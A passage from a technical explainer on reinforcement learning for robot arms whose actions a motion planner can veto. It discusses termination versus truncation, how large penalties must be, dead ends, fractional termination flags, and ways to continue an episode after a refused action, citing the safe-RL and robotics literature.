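Episodes also end because of time limits. The engineer might reset the arm after 300 steps so that it practises from many starting positions, even though nothing has gone wrong and the arm would carry on in real use. This kind of ending is called a truncation. The learner should still estimate what would have followed, so $d$ stays at 0. A termination is an ending that the learner treats as final, with $d$ at 1.

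*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed what goes wrong when a program treats a time limit as a termination. The same state gets contradictory targets, depending on whether time ran out there, and the learner ends up with roughly their average. In the earlier example of the state 11 steps from the goal, if one good action in ten falls on the time limit and the program marks it as a termination, the target is 0.81 nine times and −0.01 the tenth time, or 0.73 on average. The error also changes during training, because an improving policy reaches different states at different times, so records stored earlier become misleading.

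In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move subtracted 1 from the total reward, and each episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as final always headed for the nearer goal, even when it didn't have time to get there. When the researchers kept the value estimate at the time limit, the agent learned to head for the larger reward. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot with this correction in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

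Later work on simulated walking robots found a similar benefit. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), handling time limits correctly raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%, although the robots could learn without this. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains, especially for robots that often reach the time limit.

If the deadline is real, for example because a conveyor belt carries the part away after ten seconds, the ending is a termination. Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the policy's observations, because the same configuration is worth less with one second left than with nine.

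The mistake is easy to make in code. In the older version of Gym, a common interface between learning programs and simulated or real robots, each step returned a single flag called "done". With only that flag, the learner can't distinguish a veto from a time limit. The example in *Training a real robot to push objects* has this form and resets whenever the flag is true. Newer code, such as the robot-simulation tutorial *Extension*, has separate flags called "terminated" and "truncated". In the simplest veto design, a veto sets "terminated" and the time limit sets "truncated".

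It isn't obvious that a veto should count as a termination. Pardo and colleagues advise keeping the value estimate after any ending that the environment itself did not cause. Strictly applied, their rule would make a veto a truncation, because the arm is intact and could continue. Wagener and colleagues make the checker part of the task, so a veto is a termination. Both choices are consistent, but they teach the policy different things. If a veto is a truncation with no penalty, the policy learns that a refused action wastes a step, which is true as long as the checker is there. Termination teaches it that the action ruins the attempt, which is closer to the truth if the checker will later be removed.

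Some refusals have little to do with danger, such as when the planner runs out of time or the camera stops sending images. Recording these refusals as terminations teaches the learner that a good action was worthless. It would be better to record a truncation without a penalty, or to discard the record, but both options require a checker that reports why it refused.

### MoveRL

*MoveRL* (Liu, De Winter and colleagues, 2022) probably describes the closest published match to a planner veto, a system built around MoveIt, the planning package described above. The system connects learning algorithms written for Gym to ROS, the software layer that many robots run on, so the same learner can control a simulated arm or a real one. MoveIt sits between the learner and the arm and blocks any action that would lead to a collision. Liu and colleagues tested the system with PPO, a standard learning algorithm,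 on a simulated commercial arm among moving obstacles.

*MoveRL* reports in its abstract that the arm avoided collisions almost perfectly, even early in training. An untrained policy proposes many bad movements, so MoveIt must be responsible for most of this. The few remaining collisions may come from the moving obstacles, since a path that is clear when checked can be blocked shortly afterwards.

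*MoveRL* also reports that MoveIt slightly improved sample efficiency, so the learner needed somewhat fewer steps to reach the same performance. But the abstract describes MoveIt as blocking actions without specifying whether a blocked action also ends the episode. Either design could explain a small gain. Continuing the episode would give the arm more practice at the later parts of the task than it would get after a collision, while ending it would give the policy a clearer warning. *MoveRL* therefore supports vetoing colliding actions in simulation, but it doesn't settle whether a veto should end the episode.

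### Why end the episode at all?

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue for ending an episode as soon as the learner breaks a rule. They prove that, in tasks without randomness, if the reward given on early termination is low enough, the best policy for the shortened task is also the best rule-abiding policy for the full task. An engineer can then use an ordinary learning algorithm instead of a specialised one that handles constraints separately.

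They also argue that early endings save effort, because the learner doesn't have to find its way around states that it should never enter. For a simple class of tasks in which forbidden states lead only to other forbidden states, they compare how much reward a learner can lose in the worst case while it is still learning. A learner that explores everything can lose at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

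times as much as one whose episodes end early, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of forbidden ones. If 400 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the ratio is about 1.7. Their experiments with simulated walking robots had a more dramatic result: neither of the two algorithms they tried learned to walk unless a fall ended the episode.

This argument is weaker for a vetoed arm. A robot that has fallen over may spend the rest of the episode on the floor, collecting useless data. An arm whose action the checker refused hasn't moved, so it is still in free space and can usually do something sensible next. The veto has already kept it out of the forbidden region, which provides most of the benefit whether or not the episode ends. Ending the episode adds a stronger signal against the refused action but loses the rest of the attempt.

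A robot can learn even when stopping a motion neither ends the episode nor brings a penalty. In the bin-grasping system of Ibarz and colleagues, a motion that the force sensor cuts short looks to the learner like an action that had less effect than usual. For example, the arm tried to move 5 cm down but moved only 2 cm. The sensor can't replace a check made before the motion, because it reacts only after contact.

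### Short episodes and unseen late stages

Early in training, the checker may refuse a large share of the policy's proposed actions. If it refuses one proposal in five, and each refusal ends the episode, the average episode lasts five proposals. For a task that takes 40 steps, the chance of reaching the end is $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Even after the refusal rate falls to one in twenty, only about 13% of episodes get that far. If the arm has to insert a plug at step 40, the learner will have thousands of examples of leaving the starting position and hardly any of touching the socket.

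Sun and colleagues call this problem limited state visitation and consider it the main difficulty with ending episodes early. One of their tests is a maze in which stepping into lava ends the episode. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, solved an easy version in 2 of 10 trials. When they added a small memory of recent steps, it solved the easy version in all 10 trials and a harder version in 8 of 10. They think the memory helped the policy apply what it had learned to places it had not yet seen.

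Narrow passages make learning harder. Jurgenson and Tamar found that random exploration inside a passage mostly produced collisions, so the learner learned to treat the whole passage as dangerous, and the arm moved back and forth in front of the entrance without going in. In a scene with a narrow passage, the standard algorithm reached the goal in 32% of test problems, and their improved update raised this to 82%. When they also used a motion planner to solve some of the problems the policy had failed and added those solutions to the training data, success rose to 97% and learning was about four times as fast.

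This remedy suits a planner veto well because the system already has a planner. After a veto, the planner could compute a collision-free path from the start to the goal, which would give the learner the late steps it missed when the episode ended. A checker that only tests for collisions can't compute such a path.

Episodes can also start in more varied places. Pardo and colleagues recommend this when short episodes would otherwise keep the learner near a fixed start, and they mention training schemes that start close to the goal and gradually move further away. In simulation, the engineer can start an episode with the plug already at the socket, but on a real arm something has to move the plug there first.

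Later in training, the imbalance may reverse. A policy that has become good at avoiding vetoes will produce few new examples of them, and might slowly lose its ability to stay within the limits. Collisions were also rare in Jurgenson and Tamar's scenes, where more than 98% of all movements stayed in free space. A program that always predicted "no collision" would have been right just as often, so when they trained a separate network to predict collisions, they had to include collisions and goals in its training data more often than these occurred.

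### Resetting a real arm

Unlike a simulated arm, a real one has to travel back to its starting position, along a path that also needs checking. If the policy acts ten times a second, an episode of five proposals takes half a second. With a ten-second return trip, the arm would spend about 95% of its time resetting. If the arm has moved a test tube or dropped a plug, someone also has to put it back or program the arm to do so.

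The end flag and the reset are separate. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) stress that a termination in their method only cuts off future rewards in the learner's calculations and does not reset the robot. Similarly, after a veto on an arm, the program can store the penalty with the end flag set ($d = 1$) and let the arm carry on from its current configuration as if a new episode had begun there. This is less risky than carrying on after a real collision, because the arm hasn't hit anything and is still in a configuration that passed the check.

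If the planner vetoes one proposal in five, an arm that continues after each veto completes 40 approved steps in 50 proposals on average. An arm that has to start again after every veto needs about 38,000 proposals to complete 40 steps in a row, unless the policy improves in the meantime. The learner gets the same warning about each vetoed action in both cases.

If the episode continues after a veto, the arm may stay near one obstacle and produce hundreds of almost identical vetoes. If it reaches a position where the checker rejects every action, it would never leave. Resetting the arm after a set number of consecutive vetoes would deal with both problems.

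Dead ends also violate a requirement of the method by Wagener and colleagues, which is that wherever the checker refuses an action, it must allow at least one other. They prove that when this holds and the penalty is negative, the best policy never triggers a veto. Without it, the best policy may still trigger one, however large the finite penalty, because earlier rewards can outweigh the penalty. For example, a robot rewarded for each test tube it moves could earn more by continuing until the checker refuses every action than by avoiding that dead end.

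### Ending after several vetoes, or only sometimes

A program can also allow a few vetoes before it ends the episode. The learner then needs the number remaining as an input. Otherwise the same configuration would sometimes be one veto from the end and sometimes three, and the learner's targets for it would conflict, as they do with a hidden time limit. Sun and colleagues therefore add the running total of violations to the state.

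The paper also compared two learners in a simulated driving task that allowed 50 violations per episode. One kept track of its remaining allowance, while the other's episodes ended at the first violation. The second learner had fewer violations and earned more reward. This is a point in favour of ending episodes immediately, although the paper acknowledges that a strict rule can make some tasks unsolvable.

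Chane-Sane and colleagues found the reverse with a four-legged robot. Their policy had to obey more than 60 constraints, including limits on torque, joint speed and the force of each footstep. When any violation ended the episode, the robot learned nothing and its reward was zero. They suspect that an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint, so it never receives useful feedback.

Their solution is to make the end flag a fraction. It becomes the probability that the episode ends, and it grows with the size of the violation:

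$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{max}\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and $p_i^{max}$ is the highest probability the engineer allows for it. The program multiplies the step's reward by $1-\delta$ and uses $\delta$ in place of $d$ in the value target, rather than ending the episode at random. The learner loses more future reward for a larger violation, so it can learn which actions lead back to safety.

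For most limits, $p_i^{max}$ started at 0.05 and rose to 0.25 during training, which left the robot free to explore at first. With this method, the simulated robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% under a competing method for learning under constraints. *SoloParkour* (2024) used the same approach for a robot that climbs obstacles by sight, and *LoComposition* (2026) mentions an extension to algorithms that reuse stored records.

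The formula requires rewards that are never negative. If a step's reward is −1, multiplying it by $1-\delta$ moves it closer to zero, so the learner would gain from breaking a rule. *SoloParkour* avoids this by adding a bonus of 0.5 to every step's reward and setting any result that is still negative to zero. Combining the method with a negative penalty for each veto would require a similar shift in the rewards.

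To use a fractional flag on an arm, the checker has to report how badly a movement fails, which it could measure by the shortfall in clearance. Suppose the margin is 10 mm, the largest recent shortfall is 20 mm and $p^{max}$ is 0.25. A movement that would pass 8 mm from a shelf is 2 mm short, so $\delta$ is 0.025. One that would go 5 mm into the shelf is 15 mm short, so $\delta$ is about 0.19. In the state 11 steps from the goal, with no penalty, the targets for these two refused movements would be 0.78 and 0.65. With a checker that gives only a yes-or-no result, both would have the same target.

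An arm with a single collision check probably does not need this. If it starts in open space, it can make many small movements that pass, so its learner would not lack feedback as the four-legged robot's did. The problem could arise if the program also ended episodes for excess speed, torque and acceleration. Even Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum probability to 1 from the start for collisions of the robot's knees or body.

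## How large the penalty must be

A penalty that is too small can make the learner seek vetoes. Suppose an engineer wants the arm to work quickly and gives it a reward of −1 for every step. A veto ends the episode with a reward of −10, and the discount factor is 0.99. A task that takes $n$ steps then scores

$$-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

The learner scores −9.56 if the task takes 10 steps and −10.47 if it takes 11. If the task takes 11 steps or more, the learner scores better by proposing a target inside the table on its first move, so that the planner vetoes the move and the episode ends.

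A reward for finishing helps only on short tasks. With a reward of 10 on the last step, the learner will complete tasks of up to 20 steps, but at 21 steps a veto again gives a higher return. Raising the penalty to 50 instead of adding a reward moves the limit to 68 steps. Even an episode that never ends can't score below −100, so a penalty of more than 100 removes the incentive to trigger a veto for tasks of any length.

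*Harnessing Reinforcement Learning for Neural Motion Planning* avoids the problem by using much smaller rewards. Its step reward is −0.01, so with the same discount factor the worst possible total of step rewards is −1, the same as its reward for a collision.

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets its penalty multiplier, in a task without randomness, as the number of extra steps the learner may take to avoid a bad region. If each step is penalized by 1 and there is no discounting, a penalty of 10 justifies a detour of up to 10 extra steps. If going around a shelf takes 15 extra steps, the learner will prefer to trigger the veto.

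*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example. An unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away in the other direction. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and so does entering the unsafe state. The best policy goes straight to the unsafe state unless the penalty for entering it is above 2.

This failure can look like progress on a training graph, because the average reward rises as the agent learns to trigger a veto quickly. It therefore helps to plot the number of vetoes and the episode length as well.

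### A threshold that always works

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when a penalty is large enough. They call a state viable if the robot can continue from it forever without failing. Every other state is either a failure or a dead end. Their proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the robot can last at most a fixed number of steps, $T_f$, in a dead end before it fails.

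Under these assumptions there is always a finite penalty $p^*$ with the following property. For any penalty above $p^*$, every optimal policy that starts in a viable state avoids failure for ever, and it also earns as much reward as any policy that avoids failure can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are best. For a robot that acts in separate steps, the threshold is

$$p^* = \left[ R_D\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{out}-R_{in}}{\gamma} - V_{min} \right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

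The bracket compares the most that the learner could gain by giving up safety with the least it could get by staying safe:

- $R_D$ is the highest reward for a single step in a dead end or at the moment of failure. The fraction after it adds up such rewards over $T_f+1$ steps, with discounting.
- $R_{out}$ is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead to a viable state, and $R_{in}$ is the lowest reward for one that does. The learner receives this reward one step before the others, hence the division by $\gamma$.
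- $V_{min}$ is the value of the worst viable state under the best safe policy.

The last factor, $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, compensates for delay. Discounting multiplies a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the mistake by $\gamma^{20}$, so the penalty has to start out larger.

For an arm with a checker, the veto counts as the failure. The table gives the penalty threshold for several cases. Where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the threshold is for the worst case, in which dead ends give a reward of 1 per step and the worst viable state has a value of 0.

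| Reward per step | Discount factor | Longest time to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | immediate | 2.0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 20 steps | 24.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 20 steps | 82 |
| always −1 | 0.99 | immediate | 99 |
| always −1 | 0.9 | immediate | 9 |

In the first row, the learner can earn 1 for the action that leads to failure and 1 more for failing, which gives 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.0. In the second row, it can collect rewards for 20 more steps, and discounting reduces the weight of the penalty by 18% by the time it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reduction is 88%.

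Lowering the discount factor has the opposite effect when every step gives a reward of −1, because a long series of these rewards then counts for less. The threshold of 99 agrees with the figure of 100 in the opening example. In the scheme used by Massiani and colleagues, the learner receives −1 for the failing action, and −1 minus the penalty one step later. With a penalty of 99, the discounted total is −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100.

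These penalties are sufficient, but a smaller one may work, because the formula combines the most rewarding dead end with the worst viable state even if the two are at opposite ends of the workspace and the learner never has to choose between them. An engineer would rarely know $T_f$ or $V_{min}$, so the formula is more useful for showing what raises the required penalty than for calculating it.

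The smallest sufficient penalty can be large. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for being at the target position and at rest, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being close to the right height at any speed, the smallest sufficient penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect that reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, it was 136.

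An arm could have the same problem if the engineer rewards it for having its hand near the socket, because some of the rewarded configurations may be dead ends with the elbow wedged behind a shelf. Rewards that the arm can earn only in viable states never raise the threshold, and neither do extra negative rewards in dead ends. However, the engineer seldom knows exactly where the dead ends are.

Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalizing the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, since this shortens $T_f$. This is a good reason to use vetoes, which come before the collision, and to use a checker that looks ahead. If the checker refuses the action that would enter a 20-step dead end, instead of waiting for the last step, the sufficient penalty in the table falls from 24.5 to 2.0.

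### Paying once or at every step

A published penalty is only meaningful together with the way the program applies it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar threshold for a learner that receives a reward of $-C$ at every step for ever after reaching an unsafe state:

$$C > \frac{r_{max}-r_{min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{max}$$

Here $r_{max}$ and $r_{min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards, and $H^*$ is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the unsafe state it leads to. For rewards between 0 and 1, 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ only has to exceed 0.22. A penalty of 0.22 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 22, which is close to the 24.5 in the table. The two formulas differ slightly in which steps they include.

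When a veto ends the episode, the learner receives the penalty only once, because all later rewards are zero. A penalty of 0.22 copied into such a program would be about a hundred times too small.

### Dead ends and the corridor

Wagener and colleagues prove that any penalty above zero is enough if every state with a refused action also has an accepted one. They call such a set of refused actions partial.

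A policy that sometimes triggers a veto can be improved by replacing each refused action with an accepted one. The old and new policies behave identically until the first veto. From then on, the old policy receives only the penalty because the episode ends, while the new one continues and earns at least zero. The old policy was therefore not optimal.

In the first row of the table, immediate failure requires a penalty of 2.0 because the learner collects a reward of 1 for the failing action and another on failing. A veto replaces the reward for the refused action, so the learner collects neither. With both rewards set to zero, the formula also gives a threshold of zero.

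The proof requires rewards that are never negative, and Wagener and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. In the opening example, each step has a reward of -1, so triggering a veto is still attractive even if the arm has an accepted action in every state. An engineer can fix this by adding 1 to every step's reward, which makes the reward for an ordinary step zero. Discounting still favours reaching the goal sooner, though less strongly than before. Adding more than necessary can make it more rewarding to continue than to finish the task. If each step's reward were 0.5, an arm that hovered beside the socket forever would receive a discounted total of 50, compared with 10 for plugging in and ending the episode.

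Without an accepted action in every state, even non-negative rewards don't help. Suppose that an arm earns 1 for each of 10 steps into a narrow gap, and that the checker then refuses every further action. The alternative is to stay outside and earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, going in is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{10}p \approx 9.56 - 0.904\,p$$

which is positive for any penalty $p$ below about 10.6. With a penalty of 5, the best policy goes into the gap every time. The general formula gives 11.6 for this corridor, because it also allows for a reward of 1 on the final step.

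The penalty needed to deter the learner grows quickly with the length of the corridor, especially if the learner is short-sighted:

| Length of corridor | $\gamma$ = 0.99 | $\gamma$ = 0.95 | $\gamma$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10.6 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| 50 steps | 65 | 240 | 1,930 |
| 100 steps | 173 | 3,360 | 376,000 |

Wagener and colleagues conclude that no fixed penalty is large enough for every problem. In their example, the learner gets a single reward of 1 for entering a chain of states that ends in a veto. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a chain of 688 steps, even a penalty of 1,000 is discounted to less than 1, so entering the chain still gives a positive return.

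This is compatible with the finite threshold in *Safe Value Functions*, which applies to a given task with a known limit on how long a dead end can last. The engineer can then choose a penalty large enough for that task. Wagener and colleagues instead fix the penalty first and construct a task with a dead end long enough to make it insufficient. So every task with such a limit has a sufficient penalty, but no single penalty is enough for all of them.

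For many arms, the easiest solution is to accept standing still as an action. The arm's current configuration has already passed the check, so staying there should pass too if nothing else in the scene moves. The arm could still go into the gap, but it would stop at the end without a veto. It might get stuck there, which is a problem for the task, but the size of the penalty would no longer matter for safety.

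The policy itself must be able to propose standing still. Wagener and colleagues point out that a separate emergency stop doesn't meet the condition if the learner has no action of its own that avoids the intervention. The checker's margin can also rule out standing still. If the arm overshoots and stops 9 mm from a shelf, a checker with a 10 mm margin will reject every action that starts there. A simple fix is to accept any action that doesn't reduce the clearance.

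### Tasks with a fixed length

The equivalence result of Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, also requires a sufficiently large penalty. The penalty is easier to choose in their setting because episodes have a fixed maximum length $H$ and rewards are not discounted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that breaks the rules can collect at most $H$ before its episode ends, and a policy that follows them never scores below zero, so an ending reward below $-H$ is enough. Dead ends don't require a larger penalty, because without discounting the penalty counts the same after 100 steps as after one.

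Sun and colleagues used an ending reward of −10 in their lava maze and −1 in their other tasks. The maze value is sensible because episodes there last at most 32 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent that never finds the goal therefore loses at most 3.2, which is less than it would lose by stepping into the lava.

A constraint is loose if the best unrestricted policy would obey it anyway, and tight if it would not. Falling over slows down a robot that has to walk as fast as possible, so the constraint against falling is loose. In a maze where lava blocks the shortest route, the constraint against touching the lava is tight. The size of the penalty matters mostly for tight constraints, such as avoiding a shelf that stands between the arm and its target.

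A large enough penalty makes the safe policy the best one, but the learner still has to find it. Ending episodes early can reduce the effort by the ratio given in the previous section, which depends on the number of forbidden states and not on the penalty. However, it also keeps the learner close to where it started. In a test with random movements, the agent covered much less of the map when lava ended the episode than when the agent could walk across it.

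Adjusting the penalty didn't solve this problem in the maze. A better penalty can't give the learner experience of places it never reaches. A method that adjusts the penalty automatically during training solved 3 of 10 trials in the easy maze and 1 of 10 in the hard one. A method that restricts each policy update to keep violations low solved 4 in the easy maze and none in the hard one. Neither did better overall than the standard learner, and both did far worse than the version with a memory of recent steps. The memory also helped a lot when the agent always started in the centre of the map, the condition in which the learner sees the least variety.

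### Why a huge penalty is a bad idea

In theory, larger penalties never spoil the best policy, but a learner has to find that policy from noisy data. Setting the penalty to a million instead of using the formulas can therefore cause problems.

Suppose that random exploration causes a veto in 1% of the attempts that begin with a certain action. With a penalty of 1,000, vetoes lower the action's average result by 10, but about 99 in every 100 attempts lose nothing and the other loses 1,000. The learner needs nearly a million attempts to estimate that average to within about 0.1, compared with about four if the penalty is 2. Large penalties can therefore make the learner's estimates and policy updates erratic, a problem Wagener and colleagues warn about.

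A large penalty is also hard for a neural network to represent accurately. Moving a plug a few millimetres across the socket's rim may take it from being about to succeed to being about to cause a veto. With a penalty of 1,000, the network has to represent a drop in value of about 1,000 across that distance, and an error of 0.1% is as large as a reward of 1 for finishing the task. If the network smooths out the drop, it undervalues the safe side as well, and the arm stays away from the socket. Massiani and colleagues say that their proof does not hold for such approximations, because the values of safe and unsafe states then affect one another. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety is an open question. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that methods that discourage violations through costs may produce policies that do well in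 tests but have no formal guarantee.

Experiments show the same trade-off. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. In their navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that a harsher termination reward produced more cautious policies, which committed fewer violations but earned less reward.

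The best penalty size also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compared penalties for proposed actions that a safeguard has to correct. For a simulated quadrotor, only the higher penalties gave stable learning and fewer corrections. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a low penalty worked best. Reaching past a shelf resembles the navigation task more than the quadrotor task, but two tasks are too few to support a general rule.

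False rejects make large penalties even worse. If a randomized planner wrongly refuses 1% of good actions, and a task takes 40 steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, even a perfect policy gets a veto in 33% of episodes. Ignoring discounting, its average return is 0.67 minus 0.33 times the penalty. With a penalty above about 2, standing still gives a higher average return than attempting the task. The guarantee that larger penalties do no harm holds only when the same action always gets the same verdict. An engineer with an unreliable checker should reduce the false rejects, or leave timeouts unpenalized, before raising the penalty.

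### Learners that keep some randomness

Some popular algorithms reward the policy for staying unpredictable, so that it keeps exploring. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best-known example. For these learners, the proof in *Safe Value Functions* has to be weakened, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, showed. The probability of each action depends on its value $q$ and a setting $\alpha$, called the temperature:

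$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto e^{\,q(x,a)/\alpha}$$

No finite penalty eliminates unsafe proposals, because the policy gives every action some probability. If an accepted action is worth 2 more than a refused one, the policy proposes the refused action about 1/22,000 as often as the accepted one at a temperature of 0.2, and about one-seventh as often at a temperature of 1. A larger penalty widens the gap in value and can make refused proposals as rare as the engineer wants.

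*Viability of Future Actions* also proves that, above a finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is the same as it would be if unsafe actions were forbidden. An engineer can therefore train with the randomness and then run only the most likely action. In the paper's experiments, higher temperatures moved the preferred route further from the edge of a cliff and made it longer, because the policy avoided places where few safe actions remained. This behavior would be useful for an arm whose movements are not perfectly accurate.

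### Letting the learner set the penalty

Instead of guessing, a program can estimate the penalty during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task's rewards are. Their formula for tasks without discounting is

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{min},\ (R_{min}-R_{max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $\bar R$ is the reward for reaching an unsafe state, $R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and $D$ is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions determine everything and approaches 0 as the results become more random. If steps cost 1, the maximum reward is 0, episodes can last 100 steps and $C$ is 1, the penalty is 100. If $C$ is 0.5, it is 200.

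Under *ROSARL*'s definition, $C$ is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which would make the penalty infinite in almost any real task. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating a penalty. It also shows that randomness calls for a larger penalty, a point *Safe Value Functions* leaves out.

A simpler, practical version tracks the lowest and highest values that the learner has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. If the lowest is −30 and the highest is 5, the penalty for the next unsafe ending is 35. The penalty starts small, when the learner has little experience, and grows as the range of estimates widens. It can never shrink, so one very wrong estimate early in training could leave it too large.

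Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Three existing algorithms earned high rewards but still collided often, even though two of them were designed to respect safety limits. The same basic learner with the estimated penalty collided far less but earned less reward, partly because it took longer routes.

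Their method treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. They suggest scaling down the penalty for lesser harms, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. For a robot arm, the penalty could be small for a target that is out of reach and full for a predicted collision, provided that the checker reports why it vetoed the action.

### A penalty can't set a level of risk

An engineer may accept a few failures, say one in a thousand attempts, if the arm works faster in return. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example that there is not always a penalty that produces exactly the chosen failure rate.

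In a simple example, a policy chooses between a safe action with no reward and a risky action that has a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The tolerated level of risk would allow the policy to choose the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions gets the same score, so a learner might settle on taking the risky action 10% of the time, but it could just as well settle on 0% or 100%.

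Without a limit on risk, a learner can always do as well as possible by choosing one best action in each state, but with a limit it may need to choose randomly between two. When the acceptable risk is zero, it doesn't need to mix actions, because the best policy stays among the viable states.

With many possible routes, raising the penalty may move the arm to safer ones step by step. The engineer still can't predict which penalty gives which failure rate, and some rates may be unreachable because they fall between those of two routes. Algorithms that adjust the penalty during training, raising it when there are too many violations and lowering it when there are few, have the same problem. Even if they find the right value, safe and unsafe actions score the same at that value. An engineer who can tolerate some risk can set that tolerance more directly in the checker, for example by choosing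 a smaller safety margin, and then use a penalty large enough that the policy avoids every veto it can.

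## What can be done with a rejected action instead of ending the episode

If the episode continues after a veto, the program can leave the arm where it is or send the motors a different movement that passes the check.

In the earlier example of the one-metre arm, the post is at 45 degrees. With a small safety margin, the checker lets the arm turn as far as 41 degrees. The joint is at 35 degrees, and the policy can output a turn of up to 10 degrees either way. It outputs +8 degrees, which would bring the joint to 43 degrees, so the checker rejects the action. Any turn from −10 to +6 degrees would have passed.

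| Response to the refusal | Executed movement | Joint angle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode | none, then a reset | starting position |
| Stay still | none | 35° |
| Try a random valid action | anything from −10° to +6° | 25° to 41° |
| Pull the target back | +5.6° | 40.6° |
| Project to the nearest allowed action | +6° | 41° |
| Mask by scaling | +4.8° | 39.8° |

The figure for pulling back assumes that each attempt subtracts a tenth of the original proposal, so the program tries 7.2 and 6.4 degrees before 5.6 passes.

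### Staying still or pulling the target back

Keeping the arm still after a veto needs no extra computation, but the policy can keep proposing nearly the same action and being vetoed. For example, if the planner accepts moves of at most +6 degrees and the policy's proposals are normally distributed around +8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, only about one in 44 will be accepted.

Yamada, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments*, compared this with pulling the target back. Their system, MoPA-RL, trains a simulated seven-joint Sawyer arm. If the policy outputs a change of at most 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) in every joint, the arm makes it directly. For larger changes, up to 0.5 radians per joint, a motion planner searches for a path. It tries a straight line first and runs RRT-Connect only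 if the line is blocked. If the target itself is in collision, the program moves it step by step towards the current configuration until it is collision-free, then plans a path to it.

For comparison, Yamada and colleagues left the arm still after an invalid target and gave the learner the ordinary reward for its current state. It could not learn to lift an object out of a deep box or to fit a leg to a table. When they pulled the target back instead, the learner learned both tasks. They explain that pulling the target back lets the arm keep exploring even when the policy proposes an invalid target.

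The comparison is weaker evidence against staying still than it seems, because the rejected actions carried no penalty, so the learner had little reason to avoid them. Staying still can work when rejected actions are penalized, as it did for the vehicle-mounted arm in *Learning the Right Abstraction*.

Pulling the target back toward the arm's current position preserves the direction of the proposed movement and requires one more check per attempt. MoPA-RL checks only the target configuration at this stage because the planner then finds the path. If the arm moved straight to the target, the program would have to check the whole movement on each attempt.

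MoPA-RL also leaves small movements unchecked, because the arm has to touch things to push or insert them. A movement is small only if the changes in all seven joints are small. Small changes make up a tenth of each joint's range, so a policy choosing at random has a one in ten million chance of picking such a movement. For the assembly task, Yamada and colleagues therefore rescaled the policy's output so that small changes take up 70% of each joint's range, which raises the chance to about 8%. Without the rescaling, the arm did not learn to insert the table leg.

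### Trying a random valid action

In *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning*, Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2021) trained three joints of a simulated UR5e arm to move around a box. After a collision, the learner receives a reward of −10, the simulator puts the arm back by one step, and the arm makes a random valid movement. The episode ends only when the arm reaches the goal or runs out of steps. To save computation, their program doesn't check movements beforehand, so it detects a collision only after it happens. If a planner vetoes the action instead, the arm hasn't moved, so it can make the random movement without first being put back.

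A random movement moves the arm away from the obstacle, but it often undoes progress. In the example, five of eight random choices would turn the joint away from the post, and the average movement is −2 degrees. This could be a serious problem in a narrow passage, where the arm needs many correct movements in a row.

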